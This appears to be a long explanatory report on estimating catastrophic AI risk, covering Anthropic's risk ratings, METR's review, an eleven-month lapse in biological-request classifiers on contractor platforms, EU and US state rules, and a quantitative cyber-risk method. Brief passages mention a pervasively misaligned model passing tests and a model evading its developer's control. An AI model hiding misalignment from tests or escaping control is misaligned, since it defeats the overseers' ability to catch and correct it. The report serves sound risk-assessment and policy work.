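All three terms would count as "low", and their product would be 0.095³, or just under 0.09%. But the terms rise and fall together, so the correct method is to multiply them within each case and then take the average:

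0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.5³ ≈ 1.3%

This is about 15 times the first answer. About 99% of it comes from the 10% chance that Claim 1 fails.

The formula works if each term takes account of the ones before it. The three terms are then the chances of three events that must all happen. The first has a chance of 9.5%. If it happens, Claim 1 has probably failed, since the event is ten times as likely when Claim 1 fails, and the chance of the second event rises to about 29%. If both happen, the chance of the third is about 46%. Multiplying 9.5%, 29% and 46% gives the correct 1.3%. An analyst who rated the second and third events without considering the first would have called them "low".

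Anthropic makes some allowance for this by placing less confidence in its safeguards against pervasive misalignment than in those against the other two classes. thezvi argues that the allowance is too small, because if a pervasively misaligned model had passed all of Anthropic's tests, the company would have misunderstood a great deal.

### The numbers for novel weapons

Anthropic's August analysis of novel chemical and biological weapons does include some numerical ranges, which thezvi summarises. Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given group with substantial resources will try to develop such a weapon. It gives each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19. If an attempt succeeds, it estimates a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone uses the weapon or that it escapes.

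For one group making one attempt, the product ranges from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500. The overall estimates that thezvi reports are ten times as high, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Ten groups would account for the difference, but thezvi's summary doesn't include the number of groups, and he asks how many there are.

He also doubts that the steps are independent. A government that believed it could succeed would be much more likely to try, and its chance of success would depend on how much an AI model could help. A more capable model could therefore raise two of the three terms at once. Claim 1 has the same problem, but readers can discuss it more easily here because they can see the ranges.

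Anthropic also observes that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars. It thinks a novel weapon could be at least ten times as damaging. At ten times the damage, a chance of 1 in 50 per decade, or about 0.2% a year, would imply twice those expected damages. These figures describe the danger in general, not the share that remains after Anthropic's safeguards, so the company could still consistently call its own contribution "low". Readers would need to know how much the safeguards reduce the danger to check that rating.

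### METR's review of the section on automated research

METR reviewed the February section on automated research and directly tested the argument behind its risk rating. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low", mainly because it concluded from the test scores and staff survey described earlier that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate Anthropic's research.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Besides the public version, the reviewers had five passages that Anthropic had redacted from it, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Information missing from the public version is therefore unlikely to fully explain the reviewers' conclusion.

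The verdict that the argument was inadequate doesn't by itself imply that the risk was higher than "very low". An inadequate argument is a reason to change the rating if the rating is meant to express justified confidence. But if the rating is only Anthropic's best guess at a probability, the company could keep it and admit that its evidence is weak.

Anthropic's response is known mostly through METR. In a post of 8 May, METR (2026) said it was publishing two reviews, one of the report as it first received it and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. The finding of inadequate support appears in the updated review, so the expected changes did not resolve the problem. In August, Anthropic expressed less confidence about this risk than before, and its clearest tests no longer registered improvements in its models. The change fits METR's criticism,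 but the criticism may not have caused it.

Anthropic's policy didn't require this review, because Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. In February, Anthropic described its work with outside reviewers as a pilot. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, can also request a review, but it had not done so for the August report.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

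The correction to the February rating for known weapons has a different cause. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters for dangerous biological requests, did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking, as well as the logging that would have flagged suspicious conversations for reviewers. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the modestly resourced attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

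Anthropic discovered that tens of thousands of people could use the models without a safeguard it thought was in place. This gap changed exposure, but the threat model and the models' abilities were the same before and after the discovery.

Suppose one person in a million would seriously try to make a weapon if given unfiltered access. Among 50,000 contractors, the chance of including at least one such person is about 5%. If attackers deliberately apply for the jobs and raise the proportion to one in 100,000, the chance rises to about 39%. The chance of an attack is lower, since the model's help would have to be enough and the person would have to complete every later step. Still, the number of people with access and how they got it can change the risk estimate several-fold.

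The safeguard was especially important because tests of the models no longer gave much reassurance. When Anthropic introduced version 3 of its policy in February, it wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer use those tests to argue strongly that a model's risks were low. The tests couldn't establish that the risks were high either. The rating of "very low but not negligible" therefore relied heavily on the classifiers and related protections, and the classifiers weren't running on the contractors' traffic.

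After finding the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the model's defences. Staff read the 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. How reassuring this is depends on how well Claude Sonnet 5 could recognise dangerous conversations, including those whose purpose was disguised.

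Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, but it changed its February rating from "very low" to "low". In February it had not considered the feedback platforms a possible source of risk, and it wrote in August that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. To find out whether such issues exist, Anthropic would have to list every route by which people reach its models and check that the classifiers run on each one. Reading more of the contractors' transcripts can't settle the question.

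## What laws and standards require of scenarios and of estimates

Under the European Union's rules, AI developers may rate risk in words, such as Anthropic's "low". The EU's AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

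### Modelling and estimation in the EU's code

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. A developer that signs the code must assess four risks for every model the chapter covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it develops "appropriate" scenarios and decides how many to write and how detailed to make them.

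Measure 3.3 of the code then requires "systemic risk modelling" that builds on those scenarios. The glossary defines this as a structured process for "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". The drafters note that people often call this threat modelling, a term they avoided because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

Measure 3.4 is a separate duty to "estimate the probability and severity of harm". The estimate may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and the code gives three examples:

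- a score in words, such as "moderate"
- a matrix in words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact
- a matrix in numbers, with a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros

Signatories therefore need a threat model and a risk estimate, but not a quantitative risk assessment. If the criminals' success rate rose tenfold, as in the earlier extortion example, a developer with a numerical matrix would have to move the risk to another cell, but one that had rated the risk "moderate" could keep that rating.

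### How the estimate affects the decision to release a model

The code requires developers to sort each of the four compulsory risks into tiers, which they must define "in terms of model capabilities". Adding risk estimates to the definition is optional, so a developer can keep the kind of capability threshold it already uses.

The estimate has a firmer role in the next step, when the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable. The developer must consider the results of its risk analysis and leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, or safeguards that somebody switches off. It may proceed only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

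Under the code, each developer sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable and justifies them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The code doesn't explain what to do when tiers and estimates conflict, as they could if a company gave many more people access to the same model.

The developer must also report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which could make weak arguments easier to find. For example, a company that relied on filters to block dangerous biological requests would presumably have to list filter failure, and that might prompt someone to check that the filters were running everywhere.

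### "State of the art" without a list of methods

Developers must use methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" for both modelling and estimation. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as what providers of such models accept as best. It names no method of risk modelling. The code is more concrete about testing models, listing techniques such as uplift studies and suggesting that testers usually need at least 20 business days.

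Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, which makes the requirement hard to apply. A regulator who thought a rating of "moderate" was too vague would have to show that better methods existed and that they worked for AI. Developers must record why they chose a method and give that record to the AI Office on request, so the Office could at least compare their reasons. If researchers agreed on a numerical method, the requirement could become stricter without a change in wording.

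The code is not law. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains that companies can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but that following it is not conclusive evidence that they comply.

### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that follow the same template. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, provides the text of the Californian law in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

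Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it sets and applies thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months by default, of the risks from using its models internally. These provisions mention neither scenarios nor probabilities, so a developer could apparently comply using capability thresholds alone.

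California defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
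- evaded the control of its developer or user

The second item probably excludes criminals who use a model as an assistant and direct each step of an attack on a power grid, because they would be overseeing the model. A developer that limited its threat model to the legal definition could miss such cases.

The definition also sets a baseline by excluding risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (the law's term for a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore point to a textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot, to show that its model's answer adds nothing.

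New York adopted almost the same definition. An earlier version of its RAISE Act would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that the developer judged to create an "unreasonable risk" of 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. After negotiations with the governor, legislators replaced much of the text with California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the final definition, which uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

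Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The same law firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definitions and thresholds as close to those of the other two states. The law's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
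|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| What large developers assess | Catastrophic risk, with thresholds they set themselves | Catastrophic risk, defined as in California | Catastrophic risk, defined much as in California |
| Probability that the definition tolerates | None given | None given | None given |
| Independent compliance audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly |
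| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois auditors will check whether developers follow their own protocols. The law firm Akerman compares the arrangement to federal securities law, because the state requires disclosure without ruling on which models are good or bad. A developer could pass such an audit with a poor risk estimate, as long as it produced the estimate the way its framework describes. METR applied a harder test when it reviewed Anthropic's section on automated research, examining whether the argument supported the conclusion.

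California and New York also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Lawyers might prefer verbal ratings to numbers, because it would be difficult to prove that a rating of "low" was false, whereas an investigator could compare a published figure of 1 in 10,000 with the company's internal estimates. However, California exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which should protect a company that publishes an honest estimate and turns out to be wrong.

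### Why a severity cutoff is not a risk threshold

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion are severity cutoffs that determine which incidents count as catastrophic. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, they select scenarios by their damage x. A risk threshold would also need to limit the probability p of those scenarios.

Suppose a regulator turned the cutoff into a risk threshold by adding that the chance of an incident with more than 50 deaths may not exceed 1 in 10,000 a year. Three invented models, each with a single possible incident, show the difference:

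| Model | Deaths in the incident | Chance per year | Above the severity cutoff? | Within the risk threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1 in 100 | Yes | No |
| B | 60 | 1 in a million | Yes | Yes |
| C | 40 | 1 in 10 | No | Not covered |

The cutoff treats A and B alike, although A is 10,000 times as likely to cause the deaths. The words "foreseeable and material" may exclude some very remote risks, perhaps including B's, but the definition gives no figure at which a risk becomes material.

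Model C is outside this definition, but a company that caused 40 deaths could still face action under other laws. California does not automatically ban a model that could kill more than 50 people. The developer of model A would have to assess the risk, follow its framework and report truthfully, but if its framework allowed the release, nothing in the definition would prevent it.

Researchers have used the laws' cutoff to define incidents, a purpose it suits. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper explains that he and his co-authors used the laws' figures to define a major AI-enabled terrorist incident. He discusses likelihood separately, and thinks trends suggest credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now".

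### ISO standards

International standards call for more explicit reasoning about likelihood, but they don't set a limit either. ISO 31000 is a general standard for managing risk, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies it to AI. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared such standards with five developers' safety frameworks. Under the standards, an organisation identifies its risks, analyses them, evaluates them against "risk criteria" and then treats them. The organisation chooses these criteria, which it uses to judge how significant a risk is. Developers mostly use capability thresholds as their criteria, and often don't explain why they chose a threshold or how a test result relates to severity and likelihood. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI require both explanations, along with a reason for using words or numbers. They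 also acknowledge that the existing standards are abstract, weren't written for frontier AI and change slowly, since ISO reviews them every five years. California gives standards some indirect force by requiring a developer to describe in its framework how it incorporates them.

### Where regulators ask for a number

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is a complete risk threshold because it specifies an outcome, a unit of exposure and a maximum rate. At that rate, a type of aircraft that flew 50 million hours a year would have an average of one catastrophic failure every 20 years.

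No manufacturer could verify the rate through test flights, since one aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail, the chance of losing it in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. The method depends on knowing the parts, their failure rates and whether they fail independently. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers in aerospace and nuclear power can often specify failure modes in advance, whereas general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings where nobody can list all the ways it could fail.

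Regulators would also have to choose a unit of exposure for AI. A limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow one catastrophe a day from a service with a billion daily conversations, even though it sounds as strict as the aviation figure. An annual limit for each model would avoid this, though the total risk would still grow with the number of models.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, notes that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would produce estimates before a catastrophe happens. If officials wrote the scenarios, companies' estimates would also be comparable, which they are not when each developer writes its own scenarios.

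An estimate of the loss from a catastrophe would help the government judge whether insurers could pay for it. To set a premium, insurers would also need to know how often to expect one. They know what they have promised to cover, but they would probably need help from developers and governments to judge how much AI changes the frequency.

Gabriel Weil goes further, also in *AI Frontiers*. He sees a conflict of interest when developers pick their own safety auditors, and would require liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose money, at least if the catastrophe were small enough for the insurer to survive and pay claims.

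### Enforcement by late 2026

By early October 2026, California's law had been in effect for nine months. The other two state laws, New York's and Illinois's, had not yet taken effect, and the first Illinois audits were more than a year away. No penalty under California's law for an inadequate risk assessment appears to be public, and neither does any EU decision on whether a developer's risk modelling was state of the art.

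The reporting duties may affect risk estimates sooner than the penalties do. Developers must tell California about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Signatories of the EU's code must report the chain of events behind a serious incident and any relevant patterns in near misses. These records could help analysts check which scenarios occur and how often. Most of this evidence will stay with officials at first. California exempts the incident reports from its public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is due in 2027.

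## How a threat model is turned into a quantitative estimate

The EU's code and the three state laws leave the choice of method to developers. SaferAI, a French non-profit, published one candidate in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to study.
2. Break each scenario down into quantities that somebody can estimate.
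3. Estimate those quantities for a world without AI, which gives the baseline risk.
4. Pick indicators of what an AI model can do, such as its results on a set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with given results.
6. Combine the answers by computer simulation into a range of estimates for the total.

The researchers intend the method for all four risks that the EU's code requires developers to assess, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

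### The formula

For deliberate attacks, the expected harm per year is a product of four factors:

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

If an attack has several steps, its probability of success is itself a product, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the chance of completing one step after completing the previous ones. The earlier extortion example used the same four factors but had a single figure for the probability of success. Splitting that figure into steps lets analysts ask where in the attack AI would help.

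Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 criminal groups each make five attempts a year to hold companies' files for ransom. A group gets into the network 50% of the time. It then takes over an administrator's account 40% of the time, and after that it manages to encrypt the files before anyone stops it 10% of the time. Each success does $5 million of damage:

20 × 5 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1) × $5 million = $10 million a year

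Out of 100 attempts, two succeed.

### Choosing attacks and breaking them into steps

Murray and colleagues describe a cyberattack by its attacker, its target and the type of attack. The lists they used gave 560 combinations, too many to study. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), reduced them to nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and dropped unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and attacks where they expected AI to be of little help. Two pairs of scenarios differ only in the size of the target, so that the researchers could see whether AI lets attackers target bigger and better-defended victims.

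The researchers chose attacks they expected AI to help with, so finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine would not show that it does so for most cyberattacks. They also preferred familiar attacks, which works against including new ones, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars. They defend this preference for a forecast of the next 12 months because they expect new kinds of attack to be a small part of the total in that period. New attacks would also be hard to fit into the method. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium processing plant, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero.

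To find the steps of each attack, the researchers used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. They kept the tactics without which the attack would fail. Some tactics contain several techniques, which combine through AND or OR, as in an attack tree, or through CHOICE, where trying one technique rules out the other. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of deceiving an employee and an independent 20% chance of exploiting a software flaw. The chance of success is then:

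- AND: 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%
- OR, if the attacker tries both: 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%
- CHOICE: 30% or 20%, depending on which one the attacker picks

More detail in a threat model doesn't always improve the estimate. Narrow steps are easier to match to a test of an AI model, and they help to reveal bottlenecks. But to define them, analysts have to specify particular routes, and so they miss others. An expert who estimates whether a state could get into a network by any route can draw on everything they know about how states do it. If several experts estimate the steps separately, each may picture a different attack, and the combined figure may not apply to any of those attacks.

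### The baseline, and three falsified estimates

For the baseline, the researchers used crime statistics, reports from security companies and accounts of past attacks, mostly from a period when criminals made little use of AI. They therefore measure marginal risk against a world where attackers get negligible help from AI, not one where attackers use a competing developer's model. The data are poor because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations.

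A specialist reviewed each baseline. To test whether such a review would catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a ransomware scenario, along with the reasons given for those three, and gave the scenario to one reviewer.

| Step | Original best guess | Falsified best guess | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the victim's machines | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
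| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for the attacker |

The specialist objected to all three falsified estimates, and each time his comment was closer to the original figure than to the falsified one. If he had picked exactly three of the twelve estimates at random, he would have had a 1 in 220 chance of picking those three. But the researchers published his comments only on the falsified steps, so readers can't tell how many of the nine genuine estimates he also doubted. He also knew that the scenario might contain falsified values, and two of his three objections were mild. The experiment is modest evidence that a specialist notices large distortions. It can't establish that the original three figures were right, and the researchers had marked the sources for all of them as weak.

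### Linking a test task to a probability

The fourth step requires evidence of what AI models can do. Uplift trials like Anthropic's would be more informative than benchmarks, but they are expensive, and the models they test soon become obsolete. The cyber study therefore relies on two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench contains hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty. For Cybench, they used how long the fastest human team took to solve each task. For BountyBench, they combined several rankings by a language model and had a specialist check a sample.

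Experts then answered a question of this form: if this task is the hardest that an AI model can reliably do, how likely is a criminal group with full access to the model to complete this step of the attack? "Reliably" means that the model succeeds more than nine times out of ten. The experts were asked to consider what else such a model could probably do, since a model that solves a difficult puzzle is likely to have related skills. They answered similar questions about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage.

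In the invented ransomware example, the experts might raise their estimate of the chance of encrypting the files from 10% to 12% for a model that can do only an easy task, to 15% for one that can do a moderately hard task, and to 30% for one that can do the hardest. These points form a rough curve. When a developer releases a new model, analysts can run the benchmark and read the new probability off the curve without assembling the experts again.

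The curve's reliability is limited by how closely the task relates to the step. For example, neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so estimates for phishing are extrapolated from technical tasks. Each quantity is also estimated from just one benchmark, because asking about every combination of results on two benchmarks would require many more questions.

### Expert elicitation with the IDEA protocol

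The researchers collected the answers with a procedure called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates in several rounds and see one another's reasoning in between. First, each expert studies the material and makes estimates alone. Skilled forecasters then lead a group discussion of the largest disagreements. Afterwards, each expert makes a second set of estimates in private, and the researchers combine these without requiring the experts to agree.

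For each estimate, an expert gives four numbers in order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the first two. An expert might answer 8%, 30%, 15% and 80%. The protocol lets experts choose their own confidence level, which is meant to reduce the common tendency to give ranges that are too narrow.

Getting estimates from experts takes a lot of work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. A single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, called for 50 estimates from each expert in each round, covering ten quantities at five levels of difficulty. To save time, the researchers didn't ask about uplift for steps whose baseline probability was at least 85%. This loses little information, because a step that already succeeds 85% of the time can become at most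 18% more likely to succeed.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the task. Some answers suggest fatigue or inattention. One expert gave a figure that was one third of the baseline, and another gave the same figure for every task, however hard.

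The researchers also checked whether experts far from the group's average expressed more uncertainty by giving wider ranges. They measured this with a correlation, which would be 1 if an expert's ranges always widened in step with their distance from the average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation could mean that an expert was overconfident, or that they had good reasons to disagree with the group.

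### Language models as estimators

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented specialists, such as an experienced leader of simulated attacks on large companies. They instructed it to analyse the benchmark task, set a lowest and highest plausible value, weigh the arguments and then criticise its own estimate. A human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

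On the scenario that both the human experts and the language model estimated, the model's probabilities differed from the experts' by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If one estimator puts both the number of attackers and the number of attempts 70% lower than another does, and they agree on everything else, the first estimator's total will be 91% lower. In the cyber study, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

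The language model's answers were also less consistent in one respect. It sometimes estimated that attackers would get less uplift from an AI model that could do a harder task, although the researchers had told it that this model could do all the easier tasks too. But when the researchers based the same estimates on two benchmarks of similar skills, the answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. Neither result shows how accurate the estimates are, because nobody knows the true values. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since language models would be estimating the risk from language models.

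### How modest changes multiply

Suppose the experts considering the invented ransomware attack expect AI to attract ten more groups, allow each group three more attempts a year and make every step somewhat easier:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per group | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Getting into the network | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Taking over an administrator's account | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
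| Encrypting the files | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $5 million | 1 |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $63 million | 6.3 |

No factor rises by more than 60%, but the total risk is 6.3 times as high. The marginal risk, compared with a world without AI, is $53 million a year.

The cyber study distinguishes the rise in the number of attempts ("volume uplift") from the rise in the share that succeed ("efficacy uplift"). In the example, attempts increase from 100 to 240 a year, a ratio of 2.4, and the success rate increases from 2% to 5.25%, a ratio of about 2.6. Because the factors multiply, the study compares the logarithms of their ratios to work out how much each contributes to the total increase. The additional groups account for 22%, the rise in attempts per group for 26% and the higher success rate for 52%.

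The table also shows where a better AI model could add the most harm. If a model raised the chance of getting into the network to 100%, the expected harm would rise from $63 million to $90 million. If it instead raised the chance of encrypting the files to 100%, the expected harm would rise to $420 million. Encryption is the bottleneck, so a developer would learn most from testing whether its model helps with that step.

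### Simulating the uncertainty

The $63 million figure is calculated as if every estimate were exact. In the sixth and last step, the researchers use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. They first fit a curve to each expert's best guess and range for each quantity. The computer then picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's curves, multiplies the values and records the result. After many rounds, the results form a distribution that reflects how unsure the experts are.

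Drawing all the values from one expert at a time, rather than averaging each factor across experts, can change the estimate. Suppose one expert expects 20 groups with a 2% success rate, and another expects 40 groups with an 8% success rate. With eight attempts per group and $5 million per success, their totals are $16 million and $128 million, an average of $72 million. Averaging their factors first would give 30 groups and a 5% success rate, for a total of $60 million. The difference arises because the expert who expects more groups also expects them to succeed more often.

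The shape of each curve matters too. For quantities with no natural maximum, the researchers use a curve whose mean is:

(minimum + 4 × best guess + maximum) / 6

If the damage from an attack could be as low as $1 million or as high as $45 million, with a best guess of $5 million, the mean is $11 million. A long upper tail can make the estimated harm more than double the best guess.

The width of the final range depends on whether the errors are related. Suppose each of the five factors that AI changes in the ransomware example has a 90% range that runs from its best guess divided by 1.4 to its best guess times 1.4. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel out, and the total has a 90% range of roughly $30 million to $134 million. If they all go in the same direction, the range is about $12 million to $339 million.

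These ranges describe uncertainty about the average harm per year, not how much the harm varies from year to year. Even if everyone knew the average was exactly $63 million, an unlucky year with 20 successful attacks would cost $100 million. The simulation therefore doesn't produce the risk curve that Kaplan and Garrick wanted. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks in which rare, extreme losses make up much of the total, and recommend modelling those losses separately.

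### What the nine cyber models produced

The cyber study gives results for two levels of AI. The lower level represents the best AI systems of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55% of the Cybench tasks and a coding tool from OpenAI could solve 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. This level is now a year out of date. The higher level is a hypothetical AI system that can reliably do every task in both benchmarks.

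With the AI of October 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate for phishing by amateurs increased most, because the language model rated AI as already able to write personalised messages and gather information about victims. At the higher level of AI capability, estimated harm was substantially higher still.

No single factor explained the increases. In some scenarios more attackers took part, while in others each attack was more likely to succeed or did more damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because of the risk of attracting the police, according to the language model. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. It also didn't clearly lead ransomware groups to target larger victims, since the number of attackers targeting small companies grew while the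 number targeting large ones hardly changed.

The study's charts show each increase with an interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the simulated values. For ransomware attacks on small companies, the mean of the human experts' values lies above this range. More than three-quarters of the simulated values were therefore below the mean, and a minority of very high ones pulled it up. In nearly all the scenarios, the estimates became more spread out as AI improved.

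Even these ranges leave out some uncertainty, because the researchers divided the simulated harm with AI by a single average baseline figure. In the invented example, dividing a range of $30 million to $134 million by $10 million gives an increase of 3 to 13 times. If the baseline could be anything from $5 million to $20 million, the increase could be anything from 1.5 to 27 times.

AI seemed to reduce the risk in only two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. This was partly because the language model predicted that the AI tools of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that the language model often replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. In the example above, the baseline damage ranges from $1 million to $45 million, with a mean of $11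 million. If the language model raises the best guess from $5 million to $6 million but gives a range of $3 million to $9 million, the mean falls to $6 million, so the estimated harm drops by almost half even though the best guess has risen. The apparent reductions may therefore be due as much to the narrower ranges as to any effect of AI, and the narrowing could also have made some of the increases too small.

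Other simplifications raise the estimates. The researchers assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities and that defenders don't improve their own methods. They suggest that later versions could include the probability that attackers get past a model's safeguards. If safeguards had a 50% chance of keeping every group in the ransomware example from using the model, the expected harm would be halfway between $10 million and $63 million, or $36.5 million. Safeguards can remove only the marginal risk, because the groups would still carry out the attacks they could manage without AI.

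Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think comparisons between scenarios and between steps are more useful, for instance for deciding which defences to work on first. That emphasis seems right, because eight of the nine sets of uplift estimates came from a single language model. There is a wider dispute about whether any such numbers should be trusted.

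### Estimates in bands

Wisakanto and colleagues begin with the AI system instead of a list of attacks. Jackson and colleagues describe how assessors using their method go through four kinds of "aspects": the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what its setting allows it to do) and the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, assessors consider what harm could follow if the system were very good at something and if it were bad at it. They trace paths from the system to possible harms, and also work backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible.

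This search can find scenarios that SaferAI's combinations of attacker, target and type of attack would miss. For example, a criminal could take control of a competent AI agent that manages a company's backups and use it to destroy them. An incompetent agent could delete the backups by mistake, in which case there would be no attacker to list. The disadvantage is the number of possibilities, and Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming.

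To estimate how likely a harmful scenario is, assessors can multiply three probabilities:

P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

A matrix combines the likelihood band with a severity rating, from marginal to globally catastrophic, to give one of ten risk levels. Wisakanto and colleagues have turned the method into a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators, which collects the estimates for all the scenarios in a report card. Assessors must also record their evidence and assumptions so that others can see which ratings would change if an assumption were wrong.

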